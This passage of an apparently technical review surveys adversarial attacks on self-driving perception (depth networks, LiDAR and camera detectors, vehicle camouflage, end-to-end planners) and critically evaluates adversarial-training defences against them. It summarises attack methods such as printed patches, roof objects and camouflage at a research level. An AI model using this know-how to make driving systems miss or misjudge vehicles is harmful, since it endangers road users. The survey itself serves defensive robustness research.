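| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 | 6.14 | 5.04 |
| Patch on a tenth of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.84 |

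The introduction to the 2023 paper compares an error of 0.25 metres for the network trained by reconstruction with 1.18 metres for a supervised baseline, but the two differ in both the loss and the attack used in training. Reconstruction still did much better when the supervised network was trained with the same L0 attack, which gave an error of 0.94 metres, or 0.75 metres when that network learned from measured distances.

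"Error" in the table is the change from the same network's estimate for the unattacked scene, so it measures stability, not accuracy. A network that always gave the same distance would score zero. The clean error, measured against the true distances in KITTI, rules out that explanation because it rose only from 2.125 to 2.160 metres. The RMSE, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 4%. These are averages over whole images, so they could hide a larger loss of accuracy on cars.

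Training from scratch made the network more robust than retraining did, especially against larger attacks, but it raised the clean error to 2.468 metres, so there is still a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

### Why training on noise did not fail here

A classifier trained on PGD noise still missed more than half of the stop signs with stickers on them. But in the depth experiment, training on PGD noise with the reconstruction loss protected against the patch as well as L0 training did. L0 training was better when the altered area was larger. With a third of the pixels altered, the error was 0.52 metres after L0 training and 4.32 metres after PGD training.

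The noise may explain part of the difference. Its limit of 0.1 is about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 16 for the best PGD-trained sign classifier, and it covered only the car. The task may matter too, because a sticker can hide the details that distinguish one sign from another, while a patch on a car leaves the car's outline, size and the point where its wheels meet the road visible. A depth network could learn to give the patch the same distance as the car around it. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

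The choice of loss affected the patch error more than the choice of training attack did. Another loss, contrastive learning, makes the network's internal features similar for clean and attacked images without checking the estimated distance. With the same L0 perturbations, it raised the patch error to 6.40 metres, more than twice the original network's, and the clean error to 3.2 metres. This result contradicts the statement in both papers that every retrained network was more robust than the original against all the attacks.

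Pasting a car into the scenes also helped. When Cheng and colleagues altered the street images directly instead, the error under the L0 attack was 0.82 metres rather than 0.25. Varying the viewing angle made little difference, as a network trained only on head-on views had an error of 0.27 metres.

### Other cars and other attacks

The figure of 0.25 metres comes from attacks on the same black SUV that the network saw in training. For four objects it had not trained on, the errors were larger but still well below the original network's:

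| Object | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Black SUV (used in training) | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Blue saloon | 4.26 m | 0.65 m |
| White saloon | 4.26 m | 1.41 m |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m |

Training on many vehicles might narrow the gap, but neither paper tests that.

The method also worked on two other networks, DepthHints and ManyDepth. Under the L0 attack on a tenth of the pixels, retraining reduced the error from 3.19 to 0.27 metres for DepthHints and from 2.68 to 0.30 metres for ManyDepth. Retraining also protected Monodepth2 against L2 attacks, which were not used in training. The largest L2 attack shifted the original network's estimates by 13.0 metres and the retrained network's by 0.93 metres.

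Some results suggest that the test attacks could have been stronger. Auto-PGD, which is meant to improve on PGD, caused an error of 0.93 metres at ε = 0.1, while plain PGD caused 1.53 metres. The PGD attacks took only ten steps. Adversarial examples transferred from another retrained network caused an error of 0.29 metres, slightly more than the 0.25 metres from the white-box attack. A transfer attack that causes more error than a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, although the four-centimetre difference could be chance.

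More reassuringly, errors rose steadily as the attack budgets grew, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did less damage than PGD. The improvement is probably real, but a more thorough attacker would probably cause an error above 0.25 metres.

Square Attack also understates what a determined black-box attacker could do. With 5,000 queries, it shifted the undefended Monodepth2's depth estimates by only 0.92 metres. *BadPart* (2024), which Cheng also led, presents a black-box attack designed for tasks such as depth estimation. With a patch covering 2% of the image, it caused an error of 6.1 metres after 5,000 queries on a single image and 24.2 metres after 30,000. The attacks worked under different limits, since Square Attack could make only small changes to each pixel. *BadPart* concludes that no existing defence stops its attack without harming normal performance, but it did not test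 the retrained depth networks.

### A printed patch on a moving car

For the road test, Cheng and colleagues attached a printed patch to the back of a real car and filmed it while driving. The patch came from their earlier attack, *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation*. It left a hole in the car in the original Monodepth2's depth maps, as if part of the car were much farther away, but the hole was gone in the retrained network's maps.

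They published pictures and a video, but no errors in metres or number of frames. They also don't report fitting a new patch to the retrained network, so they may have tested a transferred attack. They argue that a defence that works against digital attacks will also work on the road, because printing, lighting and camera noise usually weaken an attack. That is reasonable for the same patch on the same surface, but it doesn't cover attacks that use other surfaces or objects.

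### Ordinary objects in misleading places

In *π-Jack* (2024), Zheng, Hu and colleagues independently tested the training method against a very different attack. They placed ordinary objects such as ladders, roadblocks and rubbish bins where they would distort how the network interprets perspective. The attacker chooses the object, its position and its pose, with no need to print a pattern. The average depth error across 200 real scenes was 10.1 metres. In a simulated driving system with other traffic, the attack led to collisions with vehicles or pedestrians 42.4% of the time.

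Zheng and colleagues then tried two defences. One was conventional adversarial training with 100 of their own attack objects. The other was Cheng and colleagues' training method. The errors on composite images were:

| Network | No defence | Conventional training | Cheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 14.75 m | 13.87 m | 12.33 m |
| DepthHints | 12.82 m | 10.93 m | 9.91 m |
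| ManyDepth | 11.30 m | 9.61 m | 8.72 m |

Cheng and colleagues' method did better than conventional training but removed only 16% to 23% of the error. From the description, Zheng and colleagues seem to have adapted the method to their own objects instead of testing the networks trained on altered cars. If so, the small gain is more worrying because the training included the kind of attack used in the test.

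Zheng and colleagues suggest that the method helps less here because the attack can vary only a few properties, such as pose and distance, whereas a patch can change every pixel. They also blame the small number of attack objects. Another possible reason is that the attack uses real objects, such as a ladder beside the road, rather than a false pattern that the network could learn to ignore. A depth network normally has to use nearby objects to judge distance.

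### Beyond the flat board

Cheng and colleagues argue that the flat board is realistic because most patches are on flat surfaces. Camouflage that wraps around a vehicle doesn't fit this assumption. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a repeating pattern that covers the whole body of a car. In simulation, the pattern shifted Monodepth2's estimates by an average of 12.75 metres, and by more than 20 metres from some side angles. Those angles are well outside the 30 degrees used in Cheng and colleagues' training. On a 1:24 scale model photographed outdoors, the error was 10.2 metres.

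The same attack shifted the depth estimates of Robustdepth, a network trained on simulated bad weather, by only 2.24 metres. That is a large difference for a network with no adversarial training, though the networks may differ in other ways. The experiment did not include the networks that Cheng and colleagues retrained.

Other attacks leave the target car untouched. In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) put the patch on the road. In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design natural-looking objects and placed them where they most affect the target's estimated distance. Placing four such objects in the image raised the estimated distance by an average of 46% across five networks, enough to make a car at 20 metres seem 29 metres away.

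In road tests by Chen and colleagues, a single printed object (a pile of leaves, a manhole cover or a traffic cone) raised the depth estimate by 11% for a vehicle, 18% for a cyclist and 42% for a pedestrian. They did not test hardened networks, but they suggest using their generated scenes as training data.

A newer network may offer some protection without special training. In the same comparison, the road patch raised Monodepth2's estimates by 31% but raised those of Depth Anything, a newer transformer-based network, by only 4%. But the four generated objects raised Depth Anything's estimates by 29%. There are no published results for Cheng and colleagues' method on a transformer of this kind.

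Attackers can also change the light or the camera. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light onto an object and made parts of it disappear from the depth map. Adding a second camera does not fully solve the problem, because *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes camouflage that fools networks using two. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack in which scratches on the lens distort the estimated distances. Cheng and colleagues had already warned that their training might not help with distortions at the lens, such as a drop of water.

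No one seems to have published an attack designed specifically to beat the retrained networks, although their code is public. Such a test would need more attack steps and random restarts, and attacks that make a car look closer.

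## Vehicle detectors facing adversarial objects and camouflage

A fooled object detector can miss the car ahead entirely, whereas a fooled depth network still assigns it some distance. Researchers have hidden simulated cars from detectors with a single object on the roof, and a real car with printed camouflage. Adversarial training made the roof objects far less effective, even when the researchers optimised a new object against the retrained detector. The evidence that it works against camouflage is much weaker.

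### Many boxes for one car

A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects. Each box has a position, a size and a confidence score for each class. A final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and discards others that overlap it heavily. Training uses one loss for the class and another for the position of the box. YOLO detectors also have a loss for objectness, which is whether a box contains any object. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) added this objectness loss to adversarial training.

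An attacker can change an object's label, create an object that isn't there or make a real one vanish. To make a car vanish, the attack has to suppress every plausible box around it. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, did this by minimising

$$L_{adv} = \sum_{(b,s)} -\mathrm{IoU}(b^*, b)\,\log(1-s)$$

Here b* is the car's true box, and b is a proposed box with confidence s. IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap measure used in mAP50. The sum includes every proposed box whose confidence and IoU are both above 0.1.

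In a made-up example, three boxes around a car have IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and confidences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4. They add 2.70, 1.29 and 0.26 to the loss. If the attack removes only the first box, non-maximum suppression keeps the second and the detector still finds the car. The loss is still about 1.5, so the attack also suppresses the other two boxes.

### Adversarial training with two losses

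In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors. They found that an attack on the predicted class also damages the predicted position, and vice versa, because both outputs depend on the same early layers. But the gradients of the class and position losses often point in different directions, so an attack on the combined loss can be weaker than it should be. Their method uses a single gradient-sign step to make one attacked image for each of the two losses, then trains on whichever image has the higher total loss.

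These are the mAP50 scores of an SSD detector on PASCAL-VOC, with changes of up to 8 per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Attack used in training | Clean | Class attack | Position attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Combined loss | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% |
| Class only | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Position only | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| The more damaging of the two | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

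The last version did best overall, but it lost 24 points on clean images. On COCO, a larger dataset with 80 object classes, mAP50 fell from 39.8% to 27.8% on clean images and rose from 2.8% to 16.5% under an attack from earlier work.

Later methods appeared more robust until they were tested with stronger attacks. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that earlier tests had used PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, which makes the search very coarse. They cut the step to a quarter of the budget and ran 20 steps. The method from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) had a reported mAP50 of 41.5% under the class attack, but with the smaller steps it scored 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an ordinary detector. It relied on a component that tells attacked images from clean ones, and several small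 steps evaded it.

Zhang and Wang's method held up, at 19.6%, but plain adversarial training on the combined loss scored 20.7% in the same test. The choice between the two losses therefore seems to matter less than Zhang and Wang's results suggested.

### Starting from a robust backbone

The choice of starting weights mattered more. Engineers usually take a detector's backbone, the large part of the network that extracts image features, from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues instead used a classifier that had already gone through adversarial training. In a Faster R-CNN detector on PASCAL-VOC, with the same optimiser and learning rate, this raised clean mAP50 from 58.5% to 64.7% and mAP50 under the class attack from 19.0% to 29.0%.

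Changing the optimiser and training the backbone at a tenth of the full learning rate raised the scores to 69.7% and 32.2%. With the new optimiser and the full learning rate, the scores were 54.2% and 21.2%, presumably because training overwrote the robust features. Training a downloaded robust backbone at the full learning rate can therefore remove most of its benefit.

The robust backbone also raised the scores of three different detector designs on COCO by 7 to 9 points under attack, but their clean scores were still 13 to 14 points below those of ordinary detectors. All three still performed poorly on small objects under attack, with an average precision of only 5% to 7% on a stricter scale. This is a concern for driving because distant cars look small.

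Later work has adopted the idea without testing it separately. PBCAT, a 2025 method from the same laboratory, starts from a robust backbone but was not compared with a version that starts from an ordinary one. All of these tests were digital and used faint changes across whole images.

### An object on the roof

In 2020, Tu and colleagues designed an attack on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and produces a cloud of points. They optimised the shape of one object to hide any car that carries it on its roof. The object could extend up to 0.7 metres from its centre horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically. They calculated where the laser beams would hit it and added those points to real scans from KITTI, but never built the object.

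The adversarial object hid 77.3% of the cars that the PIXOR detector found without it. A plain sphere of the same size had little effect. The attack's success rate against another detector, PointRCNN, was only 32.3%. PointRCNN proposes a box from every laser point, and a nearby car reflects so many points that the attack can't suppress all the boxes.

They tried two defences on PIXOR. The first was to train it with random shapes on the roofs of random cars. The second was adversarial training, in which they alternated one update to the object with one update to the detector and restarted from a new random shape every 30 steps. They then optimised a new object against each retrained detector:

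| Training | Optimised object | Altered couch | Altered canoe | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 74.37% |
| Random shapes | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 74.92% |
| Adversarial training | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% | 73.97% |

This is some of the best evidence for adversarial training in driving, because the attacker adapted to the defence and performance on clean scans fell by only 0.4 points. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the result. PIXOR's first step already blocks gradients, so Tu and colleagues attacked it with a genetic algorithm, which doesn't use them. The algorithm repeatedly combines and mutates the best shapes from a set of candidates.

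Training with random shapes produced most of the gain and did not worsen detection on clean scans. Part of the weakness probably came from training data that contained very little roof cargo. An ordinary couch on the roof hid the car 23.3% of the time, even before Tu and colleagues altered the couch by moving points on its surface up to 3 centimetres. Training the detector on roof cargo would therefore help even on roads with no attackers.

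The experiment covers only objects of limited size on the roof, so a larger object or one attached elsewhere might still work. It also needs repeating with real objects. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) includes a physical test in which a scanner on a moving car recorded a 3D-printed object. Baidu's Apollo driving software did not detect the object near its target position in any of the 36 frames, but the object hid only itself and the detector had no defence. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) found that objects on car roofs still strongly affected several LiDAR detectors in the CARLA simulator.

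### Adding a camera

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether the attack is harder when the object has to fool two sensors. They attacked a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera, optimising the object's colours as well as its shape and simulating its appearance to both sensors. An attack counted as successful if it hid the car or created a false detection.

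An adversarial object designed to attack both the camera and the LiDAR succeeded 49.8% of the time on scenes that self-driving cars had recorded in North American cities. The camera was clearly the more vulnerable sensor, since an object designed to attack it alone succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% for one designed to attack only the LiDAR.

Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 49.8% to 15.0% and lowered clean average precision by about half a point. Adding layers that smooth the camera features cut the success rate further, to 10.8%, with clean average precision at 83.97%, down from the original 84.64%. JPEG compression made almost no difference. It is unclear from the description whether Tu and colleagues optimised a new object against each defended detector, as they had in 2020.

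The training worked much better against missed cars than against false detections. With the smoothing layers, the share of cars hidden by the object fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share of attacks that created a false object fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues blame errors in how the detector matches pixels to laser points, which adversarial training doesn't correct. The camera takes its picture in an instant while the scanner is still turning, so the match can be a few pixels off. Features from the object on the roof can end up attached to a laser point far down the road.

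Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that training a camera-LiDAR detector against attacks on one sensor sometimes made it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training against attacks on both together reduced this problem but did not improve robustness much. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar designs and found that moderate changes to the camera images caused severe performance losses despite the radar input.

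### Camouflage seen by six cameras

A patch disappears from view when the car turns, so some attackers cover the whole body with an adversarial pattern. *RAUCA* (2024) presents a way to design such camouflage and suggests adversarial training with it as a remedy. An extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), optimises the pattern for several weather conditions and reports better results than earlier attacks in simulation and on physical objects.

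Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, who also developed RAUCA, tried the suggested remedy in October 2026. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* describes BEVCA, their attack on networks that combine six camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map of features around the vehicle. BEVCA compares this map with and without the target car and changes the car's paint until the two maps look alike. It compares only the area around the car, about 3% of the map. Comparing the whole map instead left the attack with almost no effect.

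They optimised the camouflage against one model, BEVFormer-base, and tested it on seven others as well. For the defence, they made 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car and fine-tuned each model on them. The first five models below detect vehicles, and their score is average precision. The last three mark the area each vehicle covers, and their score is IoU:

| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning |
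|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 61.8% | 19.1% | 61.5% |
| BEVFormer-small | 72.1% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 51.4% | 38.1% | 41.6% |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 75.0% | 32.9% | 68.3% |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 63.4% | 33.1% | 59.9% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 50.9% | 25.3% | 61.4% |
| Cross View Transformer | 60.9% | 30.7% | 56.7% |
| SinBEVT | 57.0% | 27.3% | 54.9% |

BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely, while BEVFormer-small regained less than half of what it had lost and BEVFormer-tiny regained about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their attack is an effective way to make models more robust.

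The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The method, which they call adversarial training, is static augmentation with one camouflage, and they report no tests with new camouflage optimised against the fine-tuned models. The models may have learned only to recognise this pattern as a car. They also report no scores for normally painted cars after the fine-tuning, so its effect on clean performance is unknown.

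Some of the recovery may have come from extra training on simulated images rather than from exposure to camouflage. The models had learned from real photographs and did poorly on simulated images. One round of training on 500 ordinary simulated samples had already doubled BEVFormer-base's average precision on the normally painted car, from 30.9% to 61.8%. Another 500 samples might have helped regardless of the car's paint. Lift-Splat-Shoot's result suggests this, since it ended up better on the camouflaged car than it had been on the normal one. A control group fine-tuned on 500 more samples of normal paint would have shown how much the extra training alone helped.

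Lyu and colleagues also printed the camouflage, stuck it on a full-size Audi and recorded 150 samples from different distances and angles. Among the samples where a detector found the car in normal paint, the camouflage hid it from BEVFormer-base in 49.6% and from three other detectors in 42.1% to 64.4%. The camouflage therefore also works outside the simulator. But none of the detectors tested had received the defensive fine-tuning, so all the evidence for the defence comes from simulation.

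In simulation, the camouflage also worked unevenly, with BEVFormer-base's average precision ranging from 0.1% to 64.1% depending on the car's distance and direction. As with road signs, a system with memory might need only one good view of the car, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

### Patch defences when the attacker adapts

The most thorough tests of detector defences since 2025 involve detecting people rather than vehicles. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, most of which find a patch and remove or cover it before detection. In the first tests, which used patches fitted to undefended detectors, the average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with the best one, NutNet.

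Adaptive attacks got past many of these defences. PAD, which uses a large segmentation model to find patches, held up well but takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a car. PAD also did worse than many of the other defences on printed patches photographed from up to 9 metres away, because it sometimes mistook people for patches.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, ran adaptive attacks on ten defences of this general type and on adversarially trained detectors. Besides a patch, they used two adversarial clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which cover most of a person's body much as camouflage covers a car. The patch results are digital, and the clothing results come from computer-generated people in photographs of real places. These are some of the mAP50 scores for a Faster R-CNN detector:

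| Defence | Clean | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training on faint changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

NAPGuard looked much stronger in Zheng and colleagues' test, where it raised average precision under the same kind of patch attack from 33.9% to 74.4%. The detectors differ, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but a drop in the gain from 40 points to 10 is what we would expect if an adaptive attacker can evade most of the defence. None of the ten defences scored above 6% against either clothing pattern. The two studies disagree about SAC, which Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke easily.

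PBCAT is a form of adversarial training that alters images in two ways at once. It places a patch at a random position on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds a faint change to the whole image. The patch's position is random because a detector could otherwise learn to use it as a clue to where the box should go. For the same reason, only half of the objects get a patch, so the detector still learns to find objects without one.

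Training on patches alone did not help in this experiment. The detector scored 35.4% against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector, and under 2% against both clothing patterns. Adding the faint changes raised the patch score to 72.8%, and choosing the squares by their gradients raised it to 77.6%. *LipSSD* (2026) warns that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, budget and loss, which may limit its protection against unseen attacks. PBCAT's results on clothing show that combining patches with faint changes can reduce this problem.

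Training on faint changes alone can also make a detector more vulnerable to the patch. It lowered the score of another detector, FCOS, from 53.9% with no defence to 29.9%, much as training YOLOv8 on stickers had weakened it against FGSM. PBCAT raised FCOS's score to 58.0%, only about four points above the undefended score.

The table probably understates the loss of clean accuracy for a car's detector, which has to recognise many kinds of object. Finding people in these test images is easy, and the undefended detector scores 96%. PBCAT builds on the training recipe that lowered the clean accuracy of Li, Chen and Hu's detectors by at least 13 points across the 80 classes of COCO.

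The physical evidence for PBCAT consists of four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The detector trained with PBCAT found the people in most frames, while the undefended detector often missed them. The videos came from the researchers who designed the clothing, so the patterns were not fitted to PBCAT.

An attacker can also adapt after each round of training. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv10 on patches, optimised new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated this for five rounds. Average precision for people on clean images fell only from 59% to 58%. Every retrained detector resisted the first patches better than the original had, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average. Training only on the latest patches could make the detector weaker against earlier ones, but keeping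 all the old patches in the training data prevented this.

Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone does not sufficiently protect a detector from such patches. Their result applies most directly to training in rounds, where the detector sees one or a few fixed patches for 100 passes through the data. This method is closer to repeated static augmentation than to PBCAT, which updates its patches throughout training. It is also closer to the approach of Lyu and colleagues, who used 500 camouflaged samples and stopped after the first round.

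## Planners trained adversarially from camera to trajectory

Unlike the single-task detectors that Bayer and colleagues retrained, an end-to-end planner such as UniAD or VAD contains a detector and several other modules. Each module uses the output of earlier ones, so a detection error can affect the path the car follows. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* presents MA2T, which Zhang and colleagues believe was the first adversarial training method for such planners. MA2T cut UniAD's planning error by 30% under the strongest of their standard attacks. The gain for VAD was much smaller, and the reported loss of accuracy on clean inputs was larger.

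### Noise before every module

UniAD has five modules, which track nearby objects, map the road, predict how other road users will move, predict which areas they will occupy, and plan the car's path. The modules mostly share features, which are lists of numbers, rather than final outputs. VAD does similar work with a more compact description of the scene and has no clear division into modules.

Ordinary adversarial training alters only the image. MA2T also alters the features that later modules receive. Each training step works as follows:

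1. Run the camera images through the planner and add up the losses of all the modules.
2. Work backwards from this total to find the gradient at the images and at the features entering each later module.
3. Change the images and features in the direction that raises the total loss, and repeat this five times within a separate budget for each.
4. Adjust the planner's weights to reduce the total loss on the altered inputs.

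Zhang and colleagues also tried aiming each change at a single module's loss, and aiming all of them at the planning loss. Both versions protected the planned path less well than aiming the changes at the total loss.

MA2T also adjusts how much each module's loss counts towards the total. Every 100 batches, it compares each module's loss L with its previous value and computes

$$R_j = \frac{L_j^{t-1}}{L_j^{t-2}}, \qquad \gamma_j = \exp\left(\frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}\right), \qquad W_j^{t+1} = 0.2\,W_j^t + 0.8\,\frac{N\gamma_j}{\sum_k \gamma_k}$$

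Here R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios R over the N modules. A module whose loss falls more slowly than the others' has a higher ratio, so it gets a larger weight W.

The published weights don't fit these formulas. If the five losses fell to 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 95% of their previous values, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify these small differences, and the weights would run from about 0.3 to 2.3 after one update. Zhang and colleagues report that the weights reached only 1.023 for planning and 0.981 for mapping. Their code may differ from the formulas, or the figures may be averages. They also report that removing the adaptive weights raised UniAD's error from 1.23 to 1.31 metres, but their main results give 1.72 metres for the same attack and defended planner.

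The evidence for the noise itself is better. Leaving it out at any one of the five points raised the error under PGD from 1.72 metres to between 1.93 and 2.17. Halving or doubling the budget at a single point also raised the error, so the method needs careful tuning. The tuning used an attack that also appears in the main results, which may make those results slightly too favourable.

Training UniAD adversarially took about a day per epoch (one pass through the training data) on eight data-centre graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from a trained planner and ran only three epochs. Two more epochs would have lowered the error under PGD only from 1.72 to 1.68 metres. UniAD's ordinary training takes 20 epochs, so training it adversarially from scratch would take nearly three weeks.

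### Planning error in metres

The table gives the planning error on the nuScenes driving dataset, in metres, averaged over three seconds. "Standard" covers four networks trained only on altered images, one with FGSM and three with PGD, each under a different norm.

| Attack | UniAD, no defence | UniAD, standard | UniAD, MA2T | VAD, no defence | VAD, standard | VAD, MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
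| None (clean) | 1.08 | 1.38–1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.14–1.28 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.30–1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.30–1.37 | 0.94 |
| PGD, L∞ | 2.43 | 1.99–2.28 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.20–1.33 | 0.89 |
| PGD, L2 | 1.62 | 1.63–1.75 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18–1.32 | 1.18 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15–2.68 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42–1.48 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, MA2T is a clear improvement on standard adversarial training. It lowered the error under AutoAttack by 0.77 metres and raised the clean error by 0.20 metres. The standard versions had higher clean errors, and two of the four either improved by less than 0.1 metres under AutoAttack or did worse than the undefended planner. However, they beat MA2T against FGSM.

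Standard adversarial training made VAD worse. Across four retrained versions and six attacks, the retrained planner had a larger error than the original in 23 of 24 comparisons. Retraining did about as much damage as the attacks, since the retrained versions had an error of at least 1.14 metres on clean images, compared with 0.93 to 1.35 metres for the undefended VAD under attack.

MA2T avoided most of this damage under attack, but it reduced VAD's error by only 0.11 metres under AutoAttack and by 0.06 metres or less under the other attacks. If the clean error of 1.08 metres is right, it also increased VAD's error in ordinary driving by 0.35 metres. Assuming every metre of error does equal harm, the defended VAD is better than the undefended one only when an attacker alters more than 76% of the frames. For UniAD, the same threshold is 21%.

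### Doubts about the attacks and the figures

The clean error reported for the defended VAD, 1.08 metres, may be wrong. Two of the attacks in the table lowered the planner's error below that figure, and examples transferred from undefended planners lowered it to about 0.72 metres. The undefended UniAD has exactly the same clean error, so the figure could be a copying mistake. If the true clean error is near 0.72 metres, MA2T did not reduce VAD's accuracy on clean images, and the assessment would be very different.

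The PGD attacks were also weak. Where Zhang and colleagues give a step size, PGD took five steps, each a fifth of the budget ε. Together the steps can move a pixel by at most ε, so a pixel that starts at one limit can't get past its original value towards the other. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps could cover almost twice the budget. The short search may explain why single-step FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD to the undefended VAD, which is a common sign of a weak test.

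The L2 results suggest the same thing. The L2 budget equals a change of 0.2 to every pixel, counting each pixel once, so it allows every change the L∞ budget allows, plus larger changes concentrated in fewer places. Yet the L2 attack caused an error of only 1.62 metres in the undefended UniAD, compared with 2.43 metres for L∞, probably because five steps were too few to make use of the larger set of changes. For the defended VAD, examples transferred from an adversarially trained network caused an error of 1.23 metres, more than any white-box attack except AutoAttack.

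Some of the gains Zhang and colleagues report in the text don't match their tables. They say planning error fell by 0.64 metres for UniAD and 0.58 metres for VAD. The UniAD figure is MA2T's advantage under AutoAttack over the average of the standard versions, and its advantage over no defence is larger. The VAD figure doesn't match anything in the table for that model, where MA2T's largest advantage over any other version is 0.44 metres.

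They also designed three adaptive attacks, which alter the features inside the planner as well as the images. One targets the total loss, one the loss of the nearest module and one the planned path. The attack on the planned path was the most damaging. Against this attack, MA2T cut UniAD's error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 metres to 2.5. The gain is large, but the defended planner still did about as badly as the undefended one did under AutoAttack.

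These adaptive attacks resemble the noise used in training and also run for only five steps. An attacker who controls only the camera images can't alter the features directly. A more informative test would alter only the images, target the planned path, and run for hundreds of steps.

### UniAD and VAD in a simulator

Zhang and colleagues also let both planners drive in the CARLA simulator. They built one universal noise pattern from simulator images and added it to every camera frame.

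| Measure | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, driving score | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD, driving score | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |
| UniAD, emergency braking | 14.54% | 7.27% | 27.41% |
| VAD, emergency braking | 14.54% | 0% | 11.8% |

According to the table, the defended VAD scored 35.39, which means that MA2T recovered about four fifths of the driving score VAD had lost under attack. The text gives the score as 26.87, which would mean a recovery of only a tenth. UniAD lost just 1.5 points under attack, so its result is weak evidence about the defence. The defended UniAD's success rate in emergency braking is 27.41%, almost twice that of the undefended planner without an attack. The same number appears as its success rate for traffic signs, so one of the two may be an error. There are no scores for the defended planners without an attack.

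UniAD's small loss may have come from the test setup rather than from UniAD. The experiment connected the planners to CARLA through the interfaces of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often ignores the planner's steering. The controller calculates one angle towards the planned path and another towards the next point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large, which happened more than half of the time in some scenarios.

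On ten test routes, UniAD scored 53.42 with the default controller and 19.76 when its own steering always reached the wheels. VAD scored about 52 either way. A program that ignored the cameras, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.57. If Zhang and colleagues used the default controller, UniAD may have survived the attack because the controller was doing much of the steering. This is less of a concern for VAD, whose score hardly changed.

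### Whether a wrong output becomes a wrong manoeuvre

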